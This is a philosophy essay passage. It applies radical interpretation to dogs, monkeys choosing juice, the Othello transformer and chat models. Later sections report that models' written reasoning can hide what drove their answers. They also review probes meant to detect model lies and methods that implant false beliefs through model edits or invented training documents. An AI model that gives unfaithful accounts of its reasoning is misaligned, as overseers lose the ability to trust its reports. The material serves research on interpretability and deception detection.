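Suppose the cat went up the oak the last time the dog chased it. The table lists five beliefs the dog might have as it barks, and shows which would be true if the cat were in the oak now and which are true with the cat in the maple.

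| What the dog might believe | If the cat is in the oak | If the cat is in the maple |
|---|---|---|
| The cat went up that oak | true | false |
| The cat went up the oldest tree in sight | true | false |
| The cat went up the tree it went up last time | true | false |
| The thing I was chasing is above me | true | false |
| The cat ran in this direction | true | true |

If the cat had gone up the oak, truth charity would give the interpreter no reason to choose between the five beliefs. In Malcolm's story only the last is true, so under truth charity she should attribute that one and conclude that the dog has made no mistake. This is a bad reason to choose it, because the belief that the cat ran in this direction doesn't explain why the dog is barking up into the branches. Rationalisation therefore excludes that belief and leaves the other four.

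With reference charity, the interpreter looks for what caused the dog's state. The chase connects that state with that cat and that oak, so the dog is wrong about them, however it thinks of them. Armstrong's reports convey roughly this. This method settles which tree the belief is about, but not whether the dog thinks of it as an oak, as a thing too steep to climb or as the place where cats go. Davidson would say that it doesn't settle even that much, since the causes of the dog's state also include the cat's surface and a momentary stage in its life, as they did with Quine's rabbit.

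Shared-meaning charity can't be applied to animals without language. Bert had the public concept of arthritis because he had picked up the word and would accept a doctor's correction. A dog may learn to run to the window when someone says "cat", but nobody can tell it that a ferret isn't a cat. Training may change how it behaves towards ferrets, but it doesn't defer to anyone about what the word covers.

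An interpreter who uses the principle of humanity has to ask what it would be reasonable to believe at the foot of the oak with a dog's senses and needs, since her own sense of smell is weaker and she doesn't want to catch cats. This favours the fourth candidate, because the dog cares where the thing it was chasing has gone, and the age of the tree makes no difference to it. It also shows which mistakes need explaining. If a strong scent of cat were blowing from the maple, it would be odder for the dog to bark at the oak than for a person to look up into it. But the less an animal is like us, the less our sense of what is natural can guide us, and it would be very little help with an octopus.

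Lewis's comparison of belief with a map suggests that the interpreter may not need to choose between all the sentences. A map with the cat marked at the top of the oak doesn't show whether the oak is the oldest tree in sight. If the dog's beliefs are like such a map, Davidson's question has no answer because it depends on a distinction missing from the map, but the dog can still be wrong about where the cat is.

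### Missiles and thermostats

Davidson compares our success in explaining what dogs do with a case where we know the same kind of explanation is wrong. Someone who sees a heat-seeking missile turn after an aeroplane might have no better explanation than that it wants to destroy the aeroplane and believes that turning will help. Davidson thinks this observer could be justified in saying so but would be mistaken. The missile moves as it does because its designers had that desire and those beliefs. He concedes that dogs' behaviour is far more varied than a missile's, and that we often have no better explanation of it than beliefs.

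Daniel Dennett draws the opposite conclusion from the same success. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we treat something as having the beliefs and desires it ought to have and predict that it will act on them. On the version of his view in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, having beliefs is just being something whose behaviour we can predict and explain well in this way. Nothing in the dog's brain has to correspond to the belief that the cat is up the oak, any more than a chair has to contain a special particle at its centre of gravity. This is a form of interpretivism that doesn't require language, as Davidson's does, and on this view Malcolm's dog has beliefs.

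The usual objection is that thermostats and laptops then have beliefs too. We can predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and thinks it is colder. One answer is that the stance adds nothing for a thermostat, since describing its switch is just as easy, whereas nobody can predict a dog from its neurons. But that makes the dog's beliefs depend on our ignorance of its brain, which looks like the wrong sort of reason for saying it has beliefs. Fellows (1998), in *Animal Belief*, accepts that beliefs may best explain why Fido runs up to bone-shaped plastic, but denies that this makes the dog literally a believer.

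Fodor and Carruthers require more than successful prediction. On their view, Fido has beliefs if he has inner states that function as beliefs and have separate components, such as one for the cat and one for the tree. This excludes thermostats, but it may exclude Fido as well. Elisabeth Camp argues that if he could combine such components freely, he could think that a cat was chasing him as easily as that he was chasing a cat, and perhaps he can't. Robert Stalnaker objects that when we say where Fido thinks the cat is, we aren't making any such claim about his brain.

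Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory Davidson had adapted for Kurt, also wrote about animals in "Animal Interpretation," which follows Davidson's essay in LePore and McLaughlin's 1985 collection. Jeffrey's theory suits animals in one respect, because its preferences are between propositions rather than sentences. A dog can prefer being let out to being shut in without having a sentence for either. An interpreter could then ask what an animal expects and how strongly it expects it, but she would also face the problem of the optimist and the pessimist with the umbrella.

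### Monkeys choosing juice

Neuroscientists have put monkeys in the position of Ramsey's gambler. In *Dopamine reward prediction error responses reflect marginal utility* (2014), Stauffer, Lak and Schultz offered two monkeys choices between a safe amount of fruit juice and a gamble that gave one of two amounts with equal chances. They varied the safe amount to find the point at which a monkey chose each option equally often. The next table uses invented figures to show how such points yield a utility curve.

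| Gamble, with equal chances | Safe amount the monkey likes as much | Utility of the safe amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ml (utility 0) or 1.2 ml (utility 1) | 0.7 ml | 0.5 |
| 0.1 ml (utility 0) or 0.7 ml (utility 0.5) | 0.45 ml | 0.25 |
| 0.7 ml (utility 0.5) or 1.2 ml (utility 1) | 0.9 ml | 0.75 |

The experimenter chooses the numbers 0 and 1 for the smallest and largest amounts, and the monkey's choices determine the other numbers. In the second row the gamble gives 0.4 ml on average, and the monkey would need a certain 0.45 ml to give it up, so the monkey is seeking risk. In the third row it would accept 0.9 ml in place of a gamble that averages 0.95 ml, so it is avoiding risk. The two real monkeys showed this pattern, seeking risk when the amounts were small and avoiding it when they were large. Their curves also predicted how they would choose between new gambles.

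The researchers then recorded from dopamine neurons, which respond when a reward is better than expected. The responses were larger where the utility curve was steeper, that is, where a little more juice made more difference to the monkey's choices. Lewis would have welcomed this neural evidence, though Quine would have excluded it.

A curve fitted to choices means little if the choices don't obey the axioms that make such a curve possible. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021) tested one of these axioms on four male rhesus macaques in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*. The continuity axiom requires that if a monkey prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it likes exactly as much as B. The choices of all four monkeys satisfied the axiom.

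Monkeys did less well on the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option not change which is better. For example, a monkey that prefers 0.4 ml for certain to an 80% chance of 0.6 ml should also prefer a 25% chance of 0.4 ml to a 20% chance of 0.6 ml, since both chances are cut to a quarter. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, tested three monkeys over several months and thousands of choices. The monkeys reversed their preference outright in only 8% of the tests, but the strength of the preference changed in 46%. People show similar shifts. A model in which the monkeys gave some chances more or less weight than their actual probabilities explained the choices better than expected utility did.

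It isn't clear whether those weights are beliefs. A monkey that treats a 20% chance as though it were 25% may think the juice will come a quarter of the time, or it may expect the juice a fifth of the time and give that expectation more influence than it should. Its choices would be the same either way. Measuring the utility curve also requires an assumption about belief. The figure of 0.5 for 0.7 ml depends on the monkey giving each outcome a credence of one half. If it expected the larger amount 60% of the time, the utility of 0.7 ml would be 0.6. Assuming that the monkey's credences match the real odds is a form of truth charity, and months of experience with the same gambles make it reasonable. But because the experimenters have to assume these beliefs to measure desire, the experiments are better evidence of graded desire than of graded belief.

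### Inverse rational control

Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, try to infer both at once. Their method, inverse rational control, assumes that the animal acts in the best way given its own assumptions about the task, which may be wrong. For each set of assumptions and costs that the animal might have, a computer works out the best way of acting and how probable this makes the animal's actual actions. The researchers keep the set that makes those actions most probable and use it to calculate the animal's credences from moment to moment.

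The test used simulated foragers rather than real animals, so the right answer was known in advance. A forager moves between boxes in which food appears and disappears out of sight. It gets unreliable cues about whether food is there, and each look in a box reduces its total reward. The foragers performed badly because they had false assumptions about the task, and the method recovered both those assumptions and what the foragers valued.

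Watching an animal over time can distinguish its beliefs from its desires, as a simplified case shows. Two foragers value food at 10 and consider only whether to open a box now. The patient forager thinks the chance of food rises by 2 percentage points a second and counts opening the box as a loss of 1, so it opens when the chance reaches 10%. The hopeful forager thinks the chance rises by 4 points a second but counts opening as a loss of 2, so it waits for 20%. Both open the box after five seconds. Now suppose both see a cue that halves the odds of food. The patient forager will wait about 9.1 seconds and the hopeful one about 8.3, so an observer with enough data can tell them apart.

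She can do this only because she has restricted what the foragers might believe. Imagine a third forager that always puts the odds of food at double what the patient one does, and values food at 5.5 instead of 10. It will open the box at the same moments as the patient forager, whatever cues it gets. To have these odds, it must think that food arrives quickly at first and then more slowly. An observer who assumes that foragers expect food at a steady rate will never consider this possibility. That assumption may be sensible for an animal that has found food arriving steadily, but the forager's choices don't support it.

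Wu and colleagues also show how to look for the inferred credences in neural activity, and they again tested the method on a simulated brain. The researcher checks whether the activity encodes the credence, whether it changes over time as the credence should, and whether it leads to the actions that the model predicts. An animal that passed these checks would have an inner state with the causes and effects of a graded belief, which is more than Dennett requires and close to what Lewis required. However, any activity that tracks the patient forager's odds also tracks odds twice as large. The recordings could therefore show that an animal has a state that rises and falls with the evidence for food without showing how likely the animal thinks the food is.

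## The Othello network: a system that has seen only move codes

Researchers can read every number in an artificial neural network and rerun it as often as they like, whereas neuroscientists can record from only a small part of a monkey's brain. This access comes close to the knowledge Lewis imagined having of Karl. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used it in *Emergent World Representations* to study a network trained on the board game Othello.

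In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li and colleagues numbered the 60 squares outside the central four and wrote each game as a list of numbers in order of play. A4 was 4, for example, and E6 was 34. They generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, to predict the next number in each list. They gave it no board, colours or rules, and nothing to indicate that square 4 is next to square 12.

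Before training, the network's first choice of move was illegal 93% of the time. After training, it was illegal 0.01% of the time in games outside the training data. To check that the network had not just memorised games, the researchers trained a second network on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and so a quarter of all possible games. The second network's error rate was still 0.02%.

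### Reading the board with a probe

A network might do this well by using a long list of correlations between moves, without keeping track of the board. To find out whether this one tracked the board, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's internal activity. After each move, each of the network's eight layers produces 512 numbers. The researchers trained probes to classify a given square as empty, black or white from these numbers, then tested them on positions they had held back.

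They tried two kinds of probe. A linear probe multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe has an extra stage that can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. The table shows each probe's error rate in the layer where it did best.

| | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 1.7% |

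*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe, rather than the network, might be working out the board from traces of the moves. The first column partly addresses this, because the same kind of probe did badly on an untrained network, whose activity also carries traces of the moves.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the network's activity is correlated with the board. The rest of the network might not use this information. That seems to be true of the single-layer network described in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). A linear probe could read the board from the network's activity, but changing what the probe read did not change the next move accordingly.

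### Changing the board with an intervention

In an intervention, researchers change a network's internal activity to see how its output changes. If there was a white disc on E6, for example, Li and colleagues would adjust the activity until the probe's output for E6 was black, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network tracks the board and uses that information, it should then predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6.

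In 1,000 tests, the researchers compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per test, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. In another 1,000 tests, the researchers created boards that could never arise in a legal game, so the network could not have memorised the legal moves for them. The average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions.

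This is radical interpretation from computational facts. The probe shows what a state is correlated with, and the intervention shows what the state does. One state normally occurs when there is a white disc on E6, and it leads the network to predict the moves that are legal when there is one. Lewis identified beliefs by causes and effects of this sort. After an intervention, the state works like a false belief, since the network makes the predictions that would be right if the disc were black.

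The evidence is also nonintentional, as radical interpretation requires. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a causal theory of content has to consider what a state does within the larger system. An interpreter who looked only at correlations would wrongly say that the one-layer network represents the board just as the larger network does.

Chalmers avoids the further question of whether any of these states is a belief by speaking of generalised propositional attitudes, which a system might have without having a mind.

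### Mine and theirs

Because the linear probes did badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network, but trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("theirs"), instead of as black or white. These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with only 75% for linear probes trained on black and white.

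The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m and t are equal, and white when they differ. Suppose the network stores m and t separately. A linear probe calculates am + bt + c, for fixed a, b and c, and this must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases give a + b + c and −a − b + c. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2c, must be positive. The two white cases give a − b + c and −a + b + c. Both must be negative, so their sum, which is also 2c, must be negative. Since 2c can't be both, no linear probe can identify the colour, even though the network stores everything needed to work it out.

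The new labels also made interventions simpler. Li and colleagues had needed repeated adjustments to change a disc's colour, but Nanda and colleagues only had to add a fixed list of numbers to the activity in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors per test when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased a disc.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows how misleading the original labels, black and white, were. Someone who remembers who played on each square but ignores captures would label 80% of squares correctly. Garg's linear probe for black and white labelled only 74% correctly, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for mine and theirs labelled 99% correctly, compared with 81% for someone who ignores captures.

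An interpreter's first choice of concepts can therefore make a representation look complicated, or even absent. Nanda and colleagues warn of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white seem natural to us because a disc keeps its colour until someone captures it. "Mine" resembles "grue" because an untouched disc switches between mine and theirs every turn. But the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of mine and theirs, and the network only had to predict legal moves. Lewis wanted interpreters to prefer natural properties. The Othello network suggests that they should also ask which properties are simple for the system's task.

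The two descriptions agree about the board. When it is Black's turn, a disc is "mine" exactly when it is black. If content is only how the world must be for a representation to be accurate, as on Lewis's map, the new labels changed the interpreter's account of how the network stores the position more than her account of what it represents.

### How far the network relies on the board

The network seems to find legal moves in two ways. Researchers often describe only the first, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) does, in which the network updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. The second may be a shortcut for nearly full boards, on which most empty squares are legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Interventions still worked at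 this stage, which suggests that the network also kept using the board.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained to predict legal Othello moves would use the board for other tasks. They assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random, retrained a network on a small number of examples, and looked at how it classified other games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A network that relies on the board should classify these sequences alike, and should classify different boards differently often enough. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training had not helped.

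The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues retrained one network to output the whole board, the board it produced often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. They concluded that the network was recovering "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

This qualifies the comparison with belief. Someone who believes it is raining can use that belief to decide whether to take an umbrella, hang out the washing or go on a picnic, whereas these networks seem to use the board for little besides predicting moves. None of this refutes the earlier results, because probes can read nearly every square, including those that make no difference to the next move, and retraining shows what a network learns easily rather than what its present states do. Interpreters can also attribute different contents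 depending on whether they rely on what the network's states correlate with or on how the network uses them. If two boards allow the same moves, a probe can tell them apart even though the network's predictions may be the same, so an interpreter who relies on correlation will attribute more detailed content than one who relies on use.

The training data matters too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports an earlier finding that a network trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another, although both openings led to the same board. The network trained on random games did not have this fault. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on that network could also distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule an illegal move had broken.

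Some networks have a state that resembles a credence. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained one on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the outermost trapped discs change colour. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. From the fifth layer on, a probe could read how probable each game was, given the moves so far, with about 90% accuracy. Among moves legal in only one game, those legal in ordinary Othello received 0.48 of the probability, and interventions could raise this share to 0.68 or lower it to 0.01. The problem of the optimist and the pessimist with the umbrella is less serious here, because the network outputs probabilities rather than a choice that also depends on desires.

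### The same codes from another source

The Twin Earth case can be applied to the Othello network, though the Othello researchers do not make this argument. The move codes are arbitrary, so something other than a board game could have produced the same lists. For example, there could be 20 million islands, each with 64 villages arranged in a square. Two clans take turns settling an empty village. They may settle one only if this traps rival villages in a straight line, and the trapped villages then change sides. A clerk numbers the villages and records the order in which the clans settle them.

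The clerk's records could match the lists of Li and colleagues exactly. A second network trained on the records in the same way, from the same starting weights, would end up with the same weights as the first. An internal state that occurs in the first network when the player about to move has a disc on E6 would occur in the second when the clan about to move holds village 34.

We can't use truth charity to decide whether the network's states are about discs or villages. Suppose a list of codes fits both a game and the history of an island. If the network is right about 63 of the 64 squares, it is also right about 63 of the 64 villages. Its mistakes don't help either, since an intervention that makes a state false of a square also makes it false of the corresponding village. Oscar and his twin had different liquids in front of them, but each network receives only codes.

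With reference charity, the interpreter traces the codes back to the process that produced them, so the first network's states are about Othello and the second's are about villages. She still has to decide how far back to go. A program generated the 20 million random games, so their "discs" were entries in a computer's memory, like the trees in Ruth's village.

We can't use shared-meaning charity to interpret either network, because neither belongs, as Bert does, to a community that uses code 34 to mean something and could correct mistakes about it. Training corrected the networks only when they predicted the wrong code, and it made the same corrections to both.

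The narrow content is the structure that the two cases share. There are 64 places arranged in lines, each empty or held by one of two sides, and a side captures places by trapping them. An interpreter can describe all this without mentioning discs or villages.

This structure doesn't even determine which square a state is about. If we rotate an Othello board 180 degrees, E6 changes places with D3, but the starting position looks the same and every legal game becomes another legal game. Researchers who numbered the squares with the board rotated this way could have produced the same lists. So nothing inside the network makes its state about E6 rather than D3. This is like the shifted scheme for the names of Kurt's friends, but here Lewis's preference for natural properties can't help, because being on E6 is no more natural than being on D3.

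An experiment by Chawla and colleagues comes close to the duplicate case. They trained one network on ordinary Othello and on a version with scrambled codes for the squares. The two versions used different lists of codes, so they were not exact duplicates. At first the probes for the two versions seemed unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. After a rotation of the 512-dimensional space of activity, the similarity was 0.98, while random probes reached only 0.68. They could also feed in an ordinary game, rotate the activity partway through, and get accurate predictions for the scrambled version. These results show that the network learned a structure that doesn't depend on which code stands for which square.

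Teleological theories explain what a state is about by what the state is for. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a selection process and concludes that language models that play Othello represent the board. But training selected both networks for the same correct predictions of the next code. A teleological theorist who says that one network's states are about discs and the other's are about villages therefore has to look beyond what training rewarded to what explains the order of the codes. A third duplicate, whose weights came together by chance, would have no such history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, on which such a system can acquire content once it starts to learn from feedback. On this account, if the network were never trained, its states would never be about anything, even if it predicted every move correctly.

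## The chat model: interpreting a system without trusting its self-reports

Unlike the Othello network, a chat model often produces sentences about itself. Asked whether Madrid is the capital of Spain, it may answer "Yes, I believe it is". A radical interpreter can't take such a sentence at face value from anybody, because she doesn't yet know what the words mean. Her knowledge of a chat model's training gives her another reason for caution.

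Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein describe the two usual phases of training a chat model in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* In the first, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of existing text. People often write "I believe", so a good predictor will produce the phrase too, whether or not it believes anything. In the second, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to give more answers like those that score well. Raters may also have preferences about how the model talks about itself, and it will learn to say "As an AI, I have no beliefs" or "In my view" depending on which they like. Its denials that it has beliefs are therefore as weak as evidence as its claims to have them.

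A model's explanations of its own answers are not much more reliable. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave chat models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning supported A and didn't mention the pattern. Chalmers cites this work as a sign that such reasoning is often an inaccurate record of what happens inside a model.

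The interpreter can still use everything the model writes as behavioural evidence, but she can't assume, as Kurt's interpreter eventually did, that she knows which sentences the speaker holds true. A chat model will produce false sentences if a user asks it to play a pirate, and nothing in the sentences themselves shows that it is playing a role.

### Thought logging

Chalmers proposes to work out a system's attitudes from computational facts. His long-term goal is thought logging, which means listing a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Lewis had already suggested a format for the entries, in which each one states that a subject believes or desires, to a certain degree and at a certain time, what a certain sentence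 expresses.

Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system doesn't show whether the system represents killing humans or not killing them. An interpreter who knows which outcome it represents still needs to know whether the system expects that outcome, wants it, or is only supposing it for the sake of argument.

A complete log of attitudes would be endless, since anyone who believes that Madrid is in Spain is also disposed to believe that Madrid is in Spain or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time. In a network, active attitudes would be in the changing activity, while inactive beliefs, like your belief about the capital of France while you are asleep, would be in the fixed weights.

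Existing methods provide pieces of such a log. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a second network to re-describe a chat model's activity using 34 million units, of which only about 100 are active at once. Just under half of the units seemed to be interpretable. One responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified this unit, the model began to talk obsessively about the bridge. This method could yield a log of concepts, but not of what the model thinks about the bridge. Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer by training three probes, one to find names, one to find countries and one to match names with countries. Together the probes could read off that Greg lives in Italy, but only because the researchers had decided in advance to look for people and countries. Chalmers expects the whole project to take decades.

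### Being interpretable as a believer

It would be awkward to need a theory of mind before we could ask which folder a model takes a file to be in. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore argues that we talk to quasi-agents, which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that Madrid is in Spain if an interpreter using an appropriate scheme can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. Interpretivists offer this condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief" and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

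Kurt has quasi-beliefs too, so the prefix "quasi-" doesn't mean "not really". The prefix also doesn't help with the problems about content, because an "appropriate scheme" has to include some principle of charity. Two interpreters with different principles can therefore disagree about a model's quasi-beliefs as easily as about a person's beliefs.

They may also disagree about which entity has the quasi-beliefs. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once, playing a pirate in one and a tax adviser in another. Chalmers takes the quasi-agent to be a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation, rather than the network or the machine it runs on. Jonathan Birch thinks there is no lasting entity that could have a mind, because several models may take turns producing one character's lines. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*,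 Keeling and Street (2026) defend the idea that characters could have minds against this objection.

Other philosophers have taken up the question that Chalmers set aside. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue directly from what chat models can do. They answer questions and make suggestions, so they have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein, who summarise this argument, proceed by checking models against existing theories. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, because the models' internal states

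- carry information about it
- cause the models' outputs
- take part in recognisable reasoning
- mirror the structure of some of what they represent, such as colours and directions
- arose through a process of selection.

But on nearly every theory, belief also requires stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein find the way models play games suggestive of such dispositions, but consider the evidence inconclusive so far.

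Unstable answers make it difficult to work out what a model believes. Suppose a model says that Seville is hotter than Madrid in July when asked one way, and that Madrid is hotter when asked another. Chalmers would say that the model has no stable belief on the matter, and he compares it with people who are in between believing something and not believing it. He doesn't think such cases count against attributing to the model the beliefs it expresses however the question is worded.

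Keith Frankish is more sceptical. He thinks a chat model is playing a game whose aim is to contribute fittingly to the conversation, so what it writes about Madrid shows that it plays well, not that it has a view about the city. This explains the pirate case well. But playing a game well can require keeping track of something, as the Othello network kept track of the board. Chalmers suggests that the best way to predict text may be to have generally true beliefs about the world.

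In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretivism attributes mental states far too freely. DeVita denies that a robot vacuum cleaner really wants to survey the flat for dust, even though we can explain its behavior that way. DeVita thinks quasi-attitudes are no better, because they keep the psychological words and take out the psychology, and would replace them with diagrams of information flow. In these diagrams, something like knowledge is a path from a query through a store of information to an output. Something like belief adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, and something like desire ranks the possible outputs relative to a goal.

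The warning about vocabulary is fair, especially for words such as "fear", where people disagree about what the human state is. But the first diagram doesn't pick out anything much like knowledge, since a library catalogue also leads from a query through a store of information to an output. Even with the new terms, the interpreter has most of the work she had before, because she still has to find out what the goal in the last diagram is and say what makes an item in the store an item about Madrid.

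### Probes that assume truth

An interpreter who distrusts a model's output can look for the model's beliefs in its internal activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains that researchers hoped to detect lies by comparing what a model believes with what it writes. In an early attempt, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a model's activity as it processed statements that people had labelled true or false. On new statements, the probes matched the labels 71% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the model.

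This method uses truth charity. The labels record what is true, not what the model believes, so the probe can find beliefs only if the model mostly represents truths as true. Suppose a model has beliefs about 1,000 statements and is wrong about 100 of them. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would match 900 of the labels. Another probe, which detected whether a statement is the kind that appears in textbooks, might match all 1,000. Training would favour the second probe, which would miss the 100 mistaken beliefs that someone looking for lies or errors would most want to find.

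In 2024, Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on statements containing "not" and found that the probes often did little better than guessing. This could happen if, for example, a probe responded only to whether a city and a country usually go together.

| Statement | Correct label | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid is in Spain | true | true |
| Madrid is in Peru | false | false |
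| Madrid is not in Spain | false | true |
| Madrid is not in Peru | true | false |

Researchers who used only statements like the first two would find the probe right every time, even though it is wrong every time on statements like the last two.

### Probes that assume coherence

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. They turn each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no. The probe gives each statement a number between 0 and 1, which we can call p and q. Training makes the following penalty as small as possible:

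(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first part is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second part stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25, one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a penalty of 0.01, and one that gives 1 and 0 has none. The method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly, across six models and ten sets of questions. It also remained accurate when the researchers prompted the models to give wrong answers.

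Here the interpreter assumes that the system's beliefs are coherent rather than that they are true. With ten questions, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to mark one statement in each pair as true and the other as false. All of them have a penalty of zero, including the one that gets every question right and the one that gets every question wrong. A simple probe can find only the assignments that match some pattern in the network's activity, but such patterns can track things other than truth. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice to each question. Probes trained on these questions tended to pick out what Alice thought.

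Kurt's interpreter would have expected this, since she could use coherence to identify his words for "not" and "and" but not to connect "Es regnet" with rain.

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for counting an internal state as belief-like:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state mostly matches the truth where we would expect the model to be well informed |
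| Coherence | It respects logical relations, such as that between a statement and its denial |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it in producing its output |

The probe that linked cities with countries fails on coherence. The one that found Alice's opinion passes on coherence but fails on accuracy, unless Alice is well informed. A textbook detector could pass on the first three, so only the fourth might exclude it. To apply the fourth, the interpreter would have to look beyond exam questions, because a model could well use textbook content to answer those. It would be more telling if the same state also guided the model's travel advice.

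### Beliefs put there by training

Researchers can check a method of finding beliefs by using it on a model that they know holds a particular false belief. One way to get such a model is to implant the belief. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues found the layers that mattered most when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered one of them so that the model produced "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

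Chalmers reports that this apparent new belief is fragile. When prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the altered model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Somebody who thought the tower was in Rome would presumably mention it when asked about Rome's towers. An interpreter who considered only the original question and the travel advice would attribute a belief to the model that the rest of its behaviour doesn't support.

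Stewart Slocum and colleagues made this kind of check systematic in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They tested whether an implanted claim affects the model's answers to questions several steps removed from it, whether it survives when someone challenges the model or asks it to scrutinise the claim, and whether probes find it represented in the same way as things the model already knew. Implanting claims through prompts or direct edits to the network worked badly. Training on many invented documents that took the claim for granted often succeeded on all three tests, but it failed for claims that contradicted basic facts about the world. Those claims remained easy to dislodge, and the network represented them differently from things it already knew.

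Someone who thinks of beliefs as a network would expect the last result. Davidson doubted that anyone could believe much about the earth while lacking most of our other beliefs about it, and a claim that conflicts with everything else a model has learned has little to support it. When implanting a falsehood succeeds and a probe trained on ordinary truths classifies it as true, the probe can't simply be detecting truth. It may still be detecting what is presupposed in the training documents, but that is hard to separate from belief in a system that learned everything from documents.

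### Utilities fitted to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, also from 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used models' choices to look for desires. They repeatedly asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred, then looked for utilities that would account for the answers. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, the utilities have to predict how often it will choose each outcome.

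In a simplified version, every comparison has the same amount of random noise, and one unit of utility is the gap at which the model picks the outcome with higher utility 84% of the time. If it picks A over B and B over C 84% of the time each, the gap between A and C should be two units, and the model should pick A over C about 98% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no set of utilities fits its answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fit the answers of larger models better.

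This closely resembles Davidson's later procedure for Kurt, which began with preferences between sentences, and it has the same limits. For example, a model that prefers a new hospital to a new road may think hospitals matter more, or it may expect the road to stay empty.

When a model writes "I would choose the hospital," nothing happens as a result. Its answer is a kind of self-report, and the training that shaped how it talks about its beliefs could have shaped this too, a problem Kurt's interpreter didn't have. Choices with some result are better evidence. DeVita mentions a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues in which models given choice problems picked images of high-frequency static over other images, and music over other sounds. Static is a little like Lewis's saucer of mud, in that it's hard to see why anything would want it. Under the principle of humanity, the interpreter should look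 for a further reason for wanting it, but the principle was designed for people, and a language model may not have such a reason.

### Does "Madrid" refer to Madrid?

So far the interpreter has assumed that when a model produces "Madrid is hot in July", the sentence is about Madrid. The model has never been there, but with reference charity this needn't matter. Most people who talk about Madrid haven't been there either, and their use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who have. The model acquired the name from those people's writing. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue on similar grounds that language models' words can refer.

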